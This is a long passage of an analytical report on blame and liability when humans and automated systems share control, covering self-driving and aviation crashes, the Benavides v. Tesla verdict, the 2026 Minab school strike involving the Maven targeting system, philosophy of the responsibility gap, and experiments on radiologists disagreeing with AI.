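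Participants put most of the fault on the person who had received control, even when she had so little chance of success that she probably could not have met any reasonable standard of care. They put less on the machine, on its developers and on the company responsible for it. The result was similar whether Avery asked about blame, cause or legal liability.

To test whether this result simply means that people blame whoever acts last, Avery replaced the machine with another person. Participants then divided the fault equally between the two people. They also assigned more fault to a person or machine the more they regarded it as capable of moral choice. It is reasonable not to blame a machine, which can't feel guilt or pay damages. But participants didn't shift the machine's share of the fault to the people who had built it or put it on the road.

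Avery calls this "fumble bias". He found that teaching participants about the difficulty of handovers might partly correct it, though he wants more research. Jurors in a real trial get some of that education, because both sides call experts and the jurors discuss the evidence before they decide. The experiments are therefore better evidence of first reactions than of verdicts. First reactions still matter, because they can influence whom a prosecutor charges and whether a defendant risks a trial.

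### What operators can fairly answer for

A defender of the Arizona prosecution could reply that Vasquez was still responsible, even if the system was badly designed. She had accepted a job that consisted of watching the road, and Uber had trained her for it. The NTSB ruled out her experience, her knowledge of the system, fatigue and intoxication as factors in the crash. Of the four conditions for effective oversight, she had power over the car and could have gained access to the facts by looking up. People whose work is to protect others can be careless, and a rule that excused them whenever a machine was involved would give them less reason to pay attention.

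This reply is right about Vasquez's share of the blame. Anyone who is bored eventually loses attention, but she was 19 minutes into the automated drive and had chosen to stream a programme. But it doesn't justify leaving out Uber's share. The NTSB describes prolonged distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a system that usually works, so Uber should have expected some operators to become distracted, even if it could not predict which ones. An operator can be at fault and still serve as a moral crumple zone if punishing her ends the search for others at fault.

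The reply is weaker for the Air France pilots. They were also trained professionals who had accepted the role, and Elish herself says they should have had enough knowledge and time to recover. But they were trying to save the aircraft. Other crews had also disregarded stall warnings, so the BEA thought different pilots might well have reacted to the first warnings as this crew did. It concluded that the design of the warning and the way pilots trained could not reliably produce the right response. If a competent replacement would probably have made the same mistake, the mistake is better evidence of a problem with the job than of a fault in the person doing it.

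### Minimum equipment lists

Aviation also has a version of the principle that works well. An airliner has so many parts that something is often out of order, and grounding it for every fault would be impractical. The manufacturer and the regulator therefore agree on a master list of equipment that may be out of order on each type of aircraft. Each airline bases its own minimum equipment list on the master list, and may make it stricter but not more lenient.

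An entry gives the number of units of an item that must work, what the crew or mechanics must do to compensate, and how long the airline has to make the repair. In the United States the standard periods are 3, 10 and 120 days, though some items have their own limits. For example, an aircraft might be allowed to fly without its weather radar if no thunderstorms are forecast along the route. Anything needed for safe flight that is not on the list must work. The captain can refuse to fly an aircraft even if the list allows it.

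These lists place less of a burden on the pilot than a general warning does. A pilot without radar does not have to look harder for storms in the dark, because the condition for flying without it keeps her away from them. Engineers decide beforehand whether a crew can manage without the part, and the airline is responsible for fixing it by a deadline. By contrast, a notice that a chatbot can make mistakes sets no conditions on its use and no deadline for the developer to fix anything.

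Air France 447 left Rio with a fault in one of its three radio management panels. Such a list can cover this kind of defect, and the BEA does not include it among the causes of the crash. The probes were a harder problem because they worked at take-off and failed only when they met certain ice crystals. Most AI tools have deficits like this. A radiologist's tool works on most scans but fails on thin bleeds, so nobody can mark it as broken before the shift begins.

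The method could still be adapted. A rule for the old probes might have required high-altitude training for every crew on routes where icing was likely, and set a date for replacing the probes. Similarly, a hospital could require a second reader for scans on which its tool is weak until the developer corrects the weakness. If the hospital did this without evidence that the second reader helps, it would repeat the mistake made with the unreliable-airspeed procedure.

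### The Boeing 737 MAX

A minimum equipment list is written for pilots who know what is on their aircraft. Boeing's 737 MAX had flight-control software, called MCAS, that could push the nose down when a sensor indicated too steep an angle. The software relied on one sensor at a time, and Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. In October 2018, a faulty sensor reading triggered it repeatedly on Lion Air flight 610 in Indonesia. The crew tried to counter it without having been told it existed, but the aircraft crashed, killing all 189 people on board.

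Some people at Boeing knew about the deficit, but those pilots did not have the information they needed to prepare for it, so it would be unfair to say they had accepted it. The company had assumed that any crew would recognise the movement of the nose as a familiar kind of fault and correct it within seconds, whatever its cause.

After the crash, Boeing and the US aviation regulator told pilots to switch off the electric motor that MCAS used if this happened again. The crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 did so in March 2019, but the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not turn the control wheel by hand to bring the nose back up. They switched the motor on again, MCAS pushed the nose down once more, and 157 people died. Unlike the first crew, the Ethiopian crew had been warned, but the fault produced conditions in which the remedy was too difficult to carry out. Regulators then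 grounded the model worldwide until Boeing had changed the software.

In January 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the regulator about MCAS and agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to resolve a criminal charge. Prosecutors tried only one person, a former chief technical pilot, and a jury acquitted him in 2022.

### Benavides v. Tesla

The criminal cases against Vasquez and the French companies could end only in conviction or acquittal for each defendant. A civil jury in many American states can instead assign each party a percentage of the fault. A federal jury in Miami did this in August 2025 in Benavides v. Tesla.

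In 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He dropped his phone and bent to look for it. The car ran through the end of a T-junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside it, and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's automatic speed control. He testified that he had expected the car to help if he made a mistake.

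Tesla argued that the driver, McGee, was solely to blame because he had pressed the accelerator and taken his eyes off the road. The plaintiffs replied that Tesla had let Autopilot operate on roads it was not designed for, had done too little to make sure drivers were watching, and had encouraged drivers to trust it too much. The jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%.

The jury set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million. It also ordered Tesla alone to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter. The company owed about $243 million in total, although the jury had put twice as much of the fault on the driver, McGee, as on the company. McGee had settled with the plaintiffs before the trial.

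The jury gave the human driver the larger share of responsibility, as in Avery's experiments, but McGee was not in an impossible position because he could have stopped the car before looking for his phone. By assigning the other third to the manufacturer, the jury formally found that a company's design choices had contributed to a death alongside a driver's carelessness. The criminal case in Tempe produced no such finding. This kind of finding gives the manufacturer a reason to improve driver monitoring for all its customers, which no single inattentive driver could have done.

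Because percentages of fault must add up to 100, each side gains by making the other look worse. Moral blame has no fixed total, so Uber's decision to remove the second operator did not make Vasquez's choice to stream a programme any more excusable. The percentages determine how much each party pays, but they should not be read as a measure of how badly each behaved.

The Benavides verdict is only one result, and Tesla had won two earlier jury trials over Autopilot crashes, both in California in 2023. In February 2026 the judge in Miami refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Tesla had said after the verdict that it would appeal, and its next recourse was the federal appeals court.

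## The missile strike on a school in Minab

A missile strike destroyed a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, on 28 February 2026. People and software had worked together to choose the US military's targets, and by late October the military had not published its investigation. The public has no record comparable to the evidence that both sides presented in open court in Miami, which allowed the jury to divide the fault for a crash. The physical facts of the strike are fairly clear, but almost everything known about AI's role comes from anonymous officials.

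### What happened, and what the US has admitted

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces (Livingstone, 2026, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*). The building had once belonged to the base. Amnesty International used satellite images to date the wall between them to between 2013 and 2016, and a Washington Post analysis carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) dates it to 2015. By then the site had begun to look like a school. *When Intelligence Fails* (Orenstein, 2026), a legal analysis for the website Just Security, mentions separate public entrances, a sports field painted on the asphalt, and blue and pink walls.

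The missiles hit during morning lessons on the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran. In March, Orenstein counted three missiles and cited reports that the second hit a prayer room where the principal had moved the children after the first. A UN fact-finding mission later counted two cruise missiles, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Either way, someone might have seen the result of the first hit in time to stop the next, but nobody has said publicly whether anyone was watching.

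The evidence that the missiles were American is strong. TIME (2026) describes fragments consistent with a Tomahawk cruise missile, though it could not verify where Iranian state media had found them. The United States is the only country in the war known to use Tomahawks, and the Israeli military told Human Rights Watch (2026) that it was "not aware" of any Israeli strikes in the area. In March two US officials told reporters that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible, according to The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026).

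Counts of the dead range from 157 to about 180. The UN mission reported 157, including 123 children, and Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian casualties, reported at least 157 dead and 95 wounded. Press reports from the spring gave higher figures: at least 165 in Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026), 168 in Livingstone's article (from UN and Iranian officials), at least 175 in The Intercept, and about 180 in Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). The UN mission's figure is probably the best available, because the mission investigated the strike and reported months after the press did.

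President Trump at first blamed Iran for the strike. The military came closest to an admission when Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, the US headquarters for the Middle East, testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg reporting. He also told Congress that the case was complex because the school was directly beside an active cruise-missile base, as Statement's *US Investigation Into Strike on Iranian School Nears Completion* (2026) reports.

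Lawmakers told reporters quoted by Egypt Independent that a general from outside Central Command submitted a first version of the investigation in April, and that Central Command then held on to it. In October, Bloomberg's sources said senior Pentagon officials planned to delay publication until after the November elections.

### How an old entry reached the target list

Central Command plans strikes with the Maven Smart System, software made by Palantir. Maven combines radar, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other data into one picture of the battlefield, and suggests which unit could strike a target and with what weapon, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Defense One (2026) explains that Anthropic's chatbot Claude is one part of Maven. No public evidence connects Claude to the choice of this target.

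In September 2026 Bloomberg reported on the unreleased Pentagon review, based on accounts from people involved in it. EconoTimes summarises the main points. Military records still listed the school as an IRGC facility, and Maven recommended it for attack on the first day. Some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much, which fits automation bias. Specialists in civilian harm did not assess the site, which Bloomberg linked to staff cuts. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), published in a partisan newsletter, adds that the review faulted outdated satellite images.

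Other reporting supports parts of this account. The outdated label came from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), according to press reports cited by Orenstein, and officers at Central Command turned it into coordinates without checking it against recent images. The Decoder, summarising a Los Angeles Times investigation, describes unconnected databases and reports that the military missed a note identifying the school. On the staff cuts, *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that in 2025 the Pentagon ended a programme that had called for mapping where civilians were before an attack.

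| Stage | What reportedly happened | What could have exposed the error |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence record | The DIA kept the military label for about ten years | A fresh look at the site after the wall appeared |
| Recommendation | Maven put the site on a list for the first day | An automatic comparison with public maps |
| Target development | Officers made coordinates from the old label | New satellite images next to old ones |
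| Civilian-harm assessment | Nobody did one | A map of schools and homes near the base |
| Legal review and approval | Not public | A question about the age of the data |

If five people check for errors independently and each catches half of them, only one error in 32 gets past all five. But if they all read the same outdated label, an error that the first person misses will probably get past the other four. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* makes a similar point, that reviewers with outdated information "would have had little reason to doubt" the target unless they compared new photographs with old ones.

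The US military had made this kind of mistake before. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, after intelligence officers looking for a Yugoslav arms agency picked the wrong building. The databases that should have caught the error still listed the embassy at its previous address. Outdated data was therefore a known deficit long before Maven existed.

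Maven also had known deficits, but knowing about them would not have helped here. Air Force Times quotes Pentagon figures, published in 2024, showing that Maven recognised objects correctly roughly 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and less than 30% of the time in bad weather. Those figures are old. More importantly, a warning about misread images gives an analyst no reason to question a building that is exactly where the database lists it.

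### Whether anyone had time to check

US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that, according to former officials, the systems had largely worked as programmed and the people behind them may have been unable to keep up.

The rate of strikes is a poor guide to the time available for review, though. A naval base does not move, and the United States chose the day the war began, so planners could have checked a fixed target like this one weeks earlier. Comparing a site's entry with recent images and public maps might take half an hour, although that is a guess and a difficult site could take much longer. At that rate, checking 1,000 targets would take 500 hours, or one day's work for about 63 people. Later in March the campaign settled at 300 to 500 targets a day, according to figures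 in Al-Monitor (2026), which would require 150 to 250 hours of checking a day. An army can assign enough people to do this if its leaders consider the checks worthwhile.

Bloomberg reported that Maven had cut the time needed to draw up target lists from hours to minutes. The Pentagon could have spent some of the saved time on verification. The people who set the pace also decided, in effect, how much checking each item would get, as at the software company that doubled its output.

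### What the law asks of people who plan and approve attacks

International humanitarian law, which governs armed conflict, permits attacks only on military objectives. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions defines these by what they contribute to military action "in the circumstances ruling at the time". The building's status in 2012 is therefore irrelevant. In case of doubt, planners must presume that a school is civilian. The United States has not joined the protocol, but Orenstein and Boothby (2026) both treat these rules as binding customary law. Boothby's *The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack* finds that the strike appears to have broken the bans on attacking civilians and civilian objects.

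American doctrine is more lenient. The Pentagon's law-of-war manual, quoted by Lawfare, forbids attacks on a school unless the available information, "evaluated in good faith", indicates a military objective. On this reading, a commander who reasonably but wrongly believes a school is a military objective has obeyed the rule. Much then depends on whether the belief was reasonable, which in turn depends on what anyone did to check it.

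Article 57 of the protocol applies here. It requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do "everything feasible" to verify that the target is not civilian, and to take all feasible precautions to spare civilians. What is feasible depends on the time and resources available. A crew that spots a missile launcher about to fire can check very little, but planners have time to study a building beside a permanent base. The American manual requires diligence but not every possible step. Even so, Orenstein thinks that relying on years-old data about a site anyone could see in commercial satellite images is hard to reconcile with the rule.

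Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law, cites the legal scholar Marko Milanovic's argument that the military could have identified the school from open sources, since journalists did. A routine check of every fixed target would have included the school, so I don't think it does much to excuse the planners that the journalists already knew which of the thousand targets to look at.

Several people share the duty to verify a target. Orenstein explains that under American doctrine, targeting officers must review intelligence from all sources and may not simply accept a label inherited from a database. Military lawyers confirm that each target is lawful, and the commander who approves it shares responsibility for verification. But a lawyer who sees only the old label will conclude that the target is lawful.

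### Mistake or war crime

A violation of the laws of war is not always a war crime. Opinio Juris' *The Iranian School Strike* (2026) gives the example of a prisoner-of-war camp that bans musical instruments. The ban violates the Third Geneva Convention but is not a war crime anywhere. In *The U.S. Strike on Minab's Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School*, Amann and Dannenbaum (2026) likewise begin with whether the strike violated the law, which is a separate question from whether any individual is guilty.

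The UN mission found reasonable grounds to classify the strike as the war crime of directing an attack at a civilian object. Lawyers have criticised its reasoning. *The Iran IIFFM's Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (Opinio Juris, 2026) finds the analysis unconvincing, and Rona argues in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran* (2026) that the mission could have made a more convincing case.

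The difficulty is the attackers' state of mind. They meant to hit this building, but from what has been reported, nobody who planned the strike knew that it was a school. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* describes the strike as a direct attack on the school based on old intelligence, rather than a missile that missed the base. Orenstein argues that the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, requires intent and knowledge, so even gross negligence is not enough. The United States is also not a party to that treaty.

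Some courts have accepted recklessness as enough. In 2003, the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held in the case of General Stanislav Galić that wilfully attacking civilians can include doing so recklessly. An officer who suspected that the data were old and approved the target anyway might meet that standard, but one who never thought about the age of the data probably would not. This is troubling because people are less likely to think about it when a system works fast and shows its results as certain.

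Command responsibility makes commanders answer for crimes by their subordinates that they should have prevented or punished. Orenstein considers it unlikely to apply because a commander must have known of the violation or consciously disregarded clear information about it. That standard is too strict for military commanders. The Rome Statute applies the conscious disregard test to civilian superiors, but requires only that military commanders should have known. Orenstein's conclusion may still be right, because the doctrine requires a crime by a subordinate, and there is none if everyone below the commander made an honest mistake.

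Orenstein thinks dereliction of duty under American military law is a better route. Prosecutors would have to prove that a service member had a duty, knew or should have known of it, and intentionally or negligently failed to perform it, but not that anyone meant to hit a school. The charge would fit an officer who was responsible for validating the target and did not do so. The offence covers only people in uniform, so it does not apply to civilian analysts, Palantir's engineers or the politicians who cut the civilian-harm staff.

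Past cases suggest that even this would be unusual. After an American aircraft destroyed a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015 and killed 42 people, the military disciplined 16 service members, including a general, but charged none of them with a crime. It reasoned that the crew had not known they were firing on a hospital.

### The responsibility gap

Philosophers had worried about a related problem for two decades. In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that we hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they can know and control its behaviour. The maker of an ordinary machine can predict what it will do, and so can an operator who follows the manual. A machine that learns changes its own rules as it gains experience, so at some point neither the maker nor the operator can predict its behaviour. If it then does harm, nobody meets the usual conditions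 for blame. Matthias thought society would have to give up such machines or accept this gap in responsibility.

Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered, and asked who could be guilty of the crime. It seems unfair to blame the programmers if they could not foresee the weapon's choices, particularly if they had warned the military that it might attack the wrong targets. It is also unfair to blame the commander if the orders did not determine what the weapon did. Nobody can punish the machine, because it cannot suffer. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons is wrong, because fighting a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for each death.

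The remark about warnings is a simple version of the principle about known deficits. Sparrow worries that a buyer who has been warned may be no better able to control the risk.

A common reply is that a commander who uses a weapon she cannot predict has knowingly risked other people's lives, and can be held responsible for that choice even if she could not foresee the particular death that resulted. We judge someone who fires a gun into a crowd in the same way. This reply works well when the risk was too high to accept, but less well when the weapon was safer than any alternative and the commander took every precaution. In that case, though, it is not obvious that anyone deserves blame.

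Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller develop this thought in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016). Engineers have long built bridges to agreed tolerances. If a bridge falls down, we ask whether the builder met the standard and whether the standard was high enough, and someone can answer each question. They think the same method would work for a weapon. Marcus Schulzke offers another reply in *Autonomous Weapons and Distributed Responsibility* (2013). He argues that many people in a chain of command shape what a weapon does, and that each can be responsible for a part.

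On the reported facts, Minab differs from the cases that Matthias and Sparrow described, in which a machine teaches itself a new rule that nobody could foresee. Maven passed on a label from the DIA's records, and people had known for decades that such labels go out of date. According to Orenstein, officials have also said that the error is unlikely to have originated with an AI tool. Orenstein adds that the software may still have lent the error "a false aura of analytical confidence". Maven did not launch anything either. David Petraeus, a retired general who once headed Central Command, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. That was his assessment and not a finding, but nothing published contradicts it.

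Sparrow's argument could fit a later version of the system better. If a model infers from patterns in images and phone signals that a building is military, and no analyst can work out why, the officer who approves the strike is closer to the commander Sparrow describes than anyone at Minab seems to have been.

### Meaningful human control

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven argued in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018) that a person who makes the final decision on every action can still lack control, for instance because she doesn't understand what she is approving. They proposed two conditions for meaningful human control, which apply to the whole arrangement of people, software and procedures.

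The tracking condition requires that the system respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. A simple test is to change a fact that ought to matter and see whether the outcome changes. American planners had a good reason not to bomb a school, but the target label was still the same about ten years after the building, formerly a barracks or something like it, had become a school. The system did not track that reason, and it would have failed in the same way if officers had done all the work with paper files. Maven may have made the process faster, which would allow such failures to happen more often.

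The tracing condition requires that the outcome be traceable to at least one person who designs or uses the system, understands what it can do, and accepts that others may rightly blame her for its effects. It is harder to say whether the Minab strike met this condition. An officer who approves a long list of targets may understand what the missiles will do but not know that one entry rests on ten-year-old data. Somebody in the Maven office or the DIA may have understood that the software used old labels without checking them, but had no say over this strike. If nobody had both this understanding and authority over the strike, the condition was not met, even though a human was involved at every step.

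The condition does not require commanders to understand every part of a modern army, which no general does. An approving officer who knew only that Maven did not check the age of its data would have known to ask how old the data was.

### Too many people to blame

The reports about Minab describe many people who could have prevented the deaths. DIA analysts could have updated the entry, and officers at Central Command could have looked at a new photograph. Palantir and the Maven office could have built the warning for old data that they built afterwards, and senior officials could have kept the civilian-harm specialists. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands, where so many people contribute to an outcome that each can blame somebody else.

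When many people share responsibility for a harm, it can seem that no one is responsible. Suppose ten people each fell a little short of their duty. None of them did anything that seems as bad as the deaths of 123 children, so people looking for one culprit whose fault matches the harm will not find one, but each of the ten is still to blame for falling short. An official who removed a safeguard against exactly this kind of error may bear a large share of the responsibility, however many others were involved.

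Semafor's sources blamed humans and not AI for the strike, while Erfan's headline said the Pentagon blamed AI. Both accounts leave out most of the chain of work and decisions that led to it. Völkerrechtsblog argues that the phrase "human error" draws attention to whoever made the last decision and away from the collection, analysis and classification that came before. Court-martialing one targeting officer could be justified, but if the inquiry stopped there, it could still make that officer a moral crumple zone.

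The military had evidence "almost immediately" that the site of the school had been struck, an official told the Associated Press in a story carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer in July. But without the investigation, outsiders cannot tell who knew about the old data, or who had the time and authority to question it. The state itself can answer for the strike in the meantime, once it admits to it, because international law makes a country responsible for what its armed forces do whether or not it can identify a guilty individual.

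### More AI to check the intelligence

According to The Yeshiva World, Central Command has made dozens of changes to Maven since the strike, together with Palantir and the Pentagon's Maven office. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts work out whether a building is military or civilian. The military has also added more public information, such as open-source reports of civilian activity, and tightened the rules for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

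There is a good case for checking target lists automatically. The school was visible in public sources, and a program can compare every entry on a list with a map, which tired people with a deadline will not do. Suppose 5 of 1,000 entries are wrong, and an automatic check flags four of them along with 2% of the correct ones. At half an hour per site, analysts could examine the roughly 24 flagged sites in 12 hours, whereas examining all 1,000 would take 500. A flag also identifies a particular building, which a general warning that data may be old does not.

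Analysts may look at the fifth wrong entry, which nobody has flagged, even less carefully than before because they know that the software has checked everything. In the hotel-review experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, warnings on some cases seem to have made people trust the AI more on the rest. A check that draws on the same outdated records would also repeat their errors. Maven still cannot correct the military's authoritative databases, so an old label stays there for the next user until a person changes it.

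Experience elsewhere gives little support for the Pentagon's new checks. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, examined the early use of military AI in Somalia and found no evidence that it had reduced civilian harm, which rose after the AI was introduced. That technology was much older, and other things in the war may have changed at the same time, so the result is weak evidence about whether the new checks will work. But it is a reason to ask for measurements. The Pentagon could run the new version on its target lists from February and publish how many errors it finds and how many it misses.

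How the military uses the time it saves also matters. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that commanders use these systems mainly to generate as many targets as possible. If faster checking leads to longer target lists, the number of mistakes could stay the same or grow even as the error rate falls. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) points out that no rule obliges the Pentagon to pause and order an independent audit after grave harm to civilians. An airline cannot keep flying a plane with a listed fault past the repair deadline, but US forces went on to strike some 13,000 targets in the first month of the war, nearly all with Maven's support.

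## How blame is assigned when a doctor and an AI disagree

The officers who approved the strike on Minab reportedly got the same wrong answer from Maven and from the military's own records, so neither source gave them a reason to doubt the other. A radiologist can have the opposite problem when an AI flags a scan, she sees nothing wrong with it, and the patient turns out to have had a brain bleed. If the patient sues in the United States, jurors with no medical training may have to decide whether the radiologist was negligent.

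Few juries have heard a case in which a doctor and an AI disagreed, so researchers have presented hypothetical ones to members of the public. In these experiments, participants judged a radiologist's mistake more harshly when the AI had correctly raised an alarm. Telling people how often the AI is wrong could make them judge the mistake less harshly.

### One mistake in five versions

A team led from Brown University, including Michael Bernstein and Grayson Baird, published the main experiment in *NEJM AI* in 2025. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports the results. Of 1,334 American adults, 652 read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed and 682 about one who missed a lung cancer. The patient with the brain bleed suffered irreversible brain damage, and the patient with lung cancer died. Each participant read one of five versions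 of the case and said whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. Answering no counted as siding with the plaintiff, who was the patient or the patient's family.

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version, and only the AI's part changed. Some participants also learned how often the AI was wrong, as one of two rates:

false discovery rate = false alarms / all the AI's alarms

false omission rate = missed abnormalities / all the scans the AI passed as normal

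| What participants read | Sided with the plaintiff, brain bleed | Sided with the plaintiff, lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI missed it too, and 1% of the scans it passes are abnormal | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| The AI flagged it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI flagged it, and half of its alarms are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

When the AI had correctly raised an alarm, the radiologist's result was 17 percentage points worse in the first case and 13 in the second. When the AI had made the same mistake as she had, her result was not significantly different from her result with no AI. So when no error rates were given, the AI could hurt her defence but did little to help it.

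In the brain-bleed case, telling participants that half of the AI's alarms were false removed the whole penalty. In the lung-cancer case, the same information lowered the figure by less than six points. With about 136 people in each group, a difference that small could easily be due to chance. The researchers suggest that people may have judged the two illnesses and their outcomes differently, but they did not test this. The evidence that error rates help a radiologist's defence therefore comes mainly from the brain-bleed case.

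Participants may have been fair to judge the radiologist more harshly when the AI had raised an alarm. An alarm gives her a reason to look again at that part of the scan, just as a colleague pointing to it would. If she barely looks, she is more careless than someone who had no warning. But if she looks carefully and still sees nothing, the alarm shows only that a machine could detect the bleed, which is weak evidence that a competent person would have seen it.

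### When half of the alarms are false

A good AI tool can still have a false discovery rate of 50% if the condition it looks for is rare. Suppose a hospital takes 1,000 head scans, and 59 of them show a bleed. The AI flags 100 scans, of which 50 show a bleed. It passes the other 900 as normal, but nine of those show a bleed. Half of its alarms are false and 1% of the scans it passes are abnormal, as in the experiment. Yet it has found 50 of the 59 bleeds and is right about 941 of the 1,000 scans.

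Of this tool's 100 alarms, 50 are false, so a radiologist who made no mistakes would disagree with those 50. Suppose a radiologist rightly dismisses 45 of the false alarms and wrongly dismisses five of the true ones. She is right in 45 of her 50 disagreements with the AI, but only the other five can lead to a lawsuit over a missed bleed. Jurors who hear about one of those five and nothing about the 45 may conclude that it is careless to disagree with the AI, unless they are also told its error rate.

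The AI's error rate doesn't show that the radiologist read this particular scan with care. In the example, an alarm raises the chance of a bleed from about 6% to 50%, which is an excellent reason to look closely, so the patient's lawyer could use the same number against her. But participants in the brain-bleed case drew the more lenient conclusion, perhaps because the number reminded them that mistakes are normal. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, Bernstein similarly suggests that people tend to think "AI is magic and gets everything perfect", and that they sympathise more with a radiologist who contradicts it once they know it makes mistakes.

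The 1% rate is easier to misread. Participants who heard it may have thought that a nearly perfect AI had missed the bleed, so the bleed must have been very hard to see. But if only 1% of a hospital's scans showed a bleed, a program that never raised an alarm would also have a false omission rate of 1%. The share of bleeds that the AI misses, which in the example is nine out of 59, or about 15%, is more informative. Participants weren't given a figure like that, and it might have made them less impressed by the AI's agreement with the radiologist.

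The share of alarms that are false also depends on how common the condition is among the patients. If the same tool examined 1,000 people of whom only five had a bleed, it would correctly flag about four and wrongly flag about 53, so 93% of its alarms would be false. A court would have to decide whether to use the developer's figure or the hospital's own. Bernstein told AJMC (2026), a journal on managed care, that hospitals should pay close attention to the alarm threshold when AI looks for rare conditions.

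A known deficit can thus serve as a defence, although in other cases it tends to move liability towards the user, depending on which mistake it explains. A documented tendency to raise false alarms helps to excuse a doctor who dismissed a correct alarm, but a doctor who trusted the AI about a thin bleed is harder to excuse if it was known to miss them.

### Reading the scan once or twice

In March 2026, the same group published a follow-up in *Nature Health*. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes how 282 participants read one of two versions of the brain-bleed case. In both, the AI correctly flagged the scan and the radiologist concluded there was no bleed. In one version, she looked at the scan once, after the AI had flagged it. In the other, she looked at it once on her own and again after seeing the AI's result.

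Nearly 75% of participants found that the radiologist who read once had failed in her duty of care, compared with 53% for the one who read twice. In the earlier experiment, the figure for a radiologist with no AI was similar, at 56%, so reading twice seems to remove most of the added blame for disagreeing with a correct alarm. This comparison is rough because the figures come from separate experiments.

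It is reasonable to think better of someone who checked her work, even though the patient in the story was no better off. Participants may have been responding to visible effort. Everett and colleagues found no sign that doctors became more accurate by answering before they saw the AI's output. A hospital could therefore adopt double reading and get better protection from lawsuits without finding more bleeds.

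Double reading adds little work if the radiologist rereads only the scans where the AI disagrees with her. If the AI raises 100 alarms per 1,000 scans and at least half match what she had already found, she would reread no more than a few dozen. The larger difficulty is that hospitals often use AI to move urgent scans to the front of the queue. A radiologist who sees a scan jump the queue already knows that the AI has flagged it, so her first reading isn't independent, and she can't change that by herself. AJMC (2026) points out that nobody knows whether double reading would help a radiologist's defence when the AI has also missed the abnormality.

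### From a written case to a verdict

The percentages from these experiments are poor predictions of how often a radiologist would lose a trial. Participants read a short description of a case and answered a question alone. Real jurors see the scan, hear expert witnesses from both sides, receive instructions from a judge and argue with one another. They must also decide whether the mistake caused the harm and how much money to award.

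The differences between the versions are more useful, but deliberation could make them larger or smaller. Suppose twelve jurors form their first opinions independently, at the rates found for the brain bleed. In the version without AI, at least seven would start on the patient's side in about 56% of juries, compared with about 92% when the AI had flagged the bleed. Research on criminal juries has long found that the initial majority usually prevails. If civil juries behave similarly, a moderate change in individual opinion could become a large change in verdicts. But one juror who understands false alarms might persuade the rest.

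Seeing the scan could influence jurors as much as the lawyers' arguments. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin, who observed that it is hard to persuade jurors to forgive a trained radiologist for missing an abnormality once someone has pointed it out and they can see it themselves. This is hindsight bias, the tendency to think that a known outcome was easy to foresee. An AI's mark on the image could strengthen this bias, because jurors would see the exact spot the software had highlighted before the radiologist decided.

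### Advice that departs from usual treatment

An AI's alarm on a scan is a factual claim, and later tests usually show whether it was right. AI can also recommend a treatment that departs from normal practice, and the doctor then has to choose between the two. The standard of care traditionally favours normal practice, so some legal scholars worried that doctors would be afraid to follow unusual AI advice even when it was better for the patient.

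Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, tested this with a story about a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI recommended either a standard or nonstandard dose of chemotherapy, the doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed. Participants imagined deciding a malpractice case and rated, from 1 to 7, whether other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision. The researchers included German physicians because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts, while American juries choose between experts hired by each side.

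| The AI's advice and the doctor's decision | US public | German physicians | German public |
|---|---|---|---|
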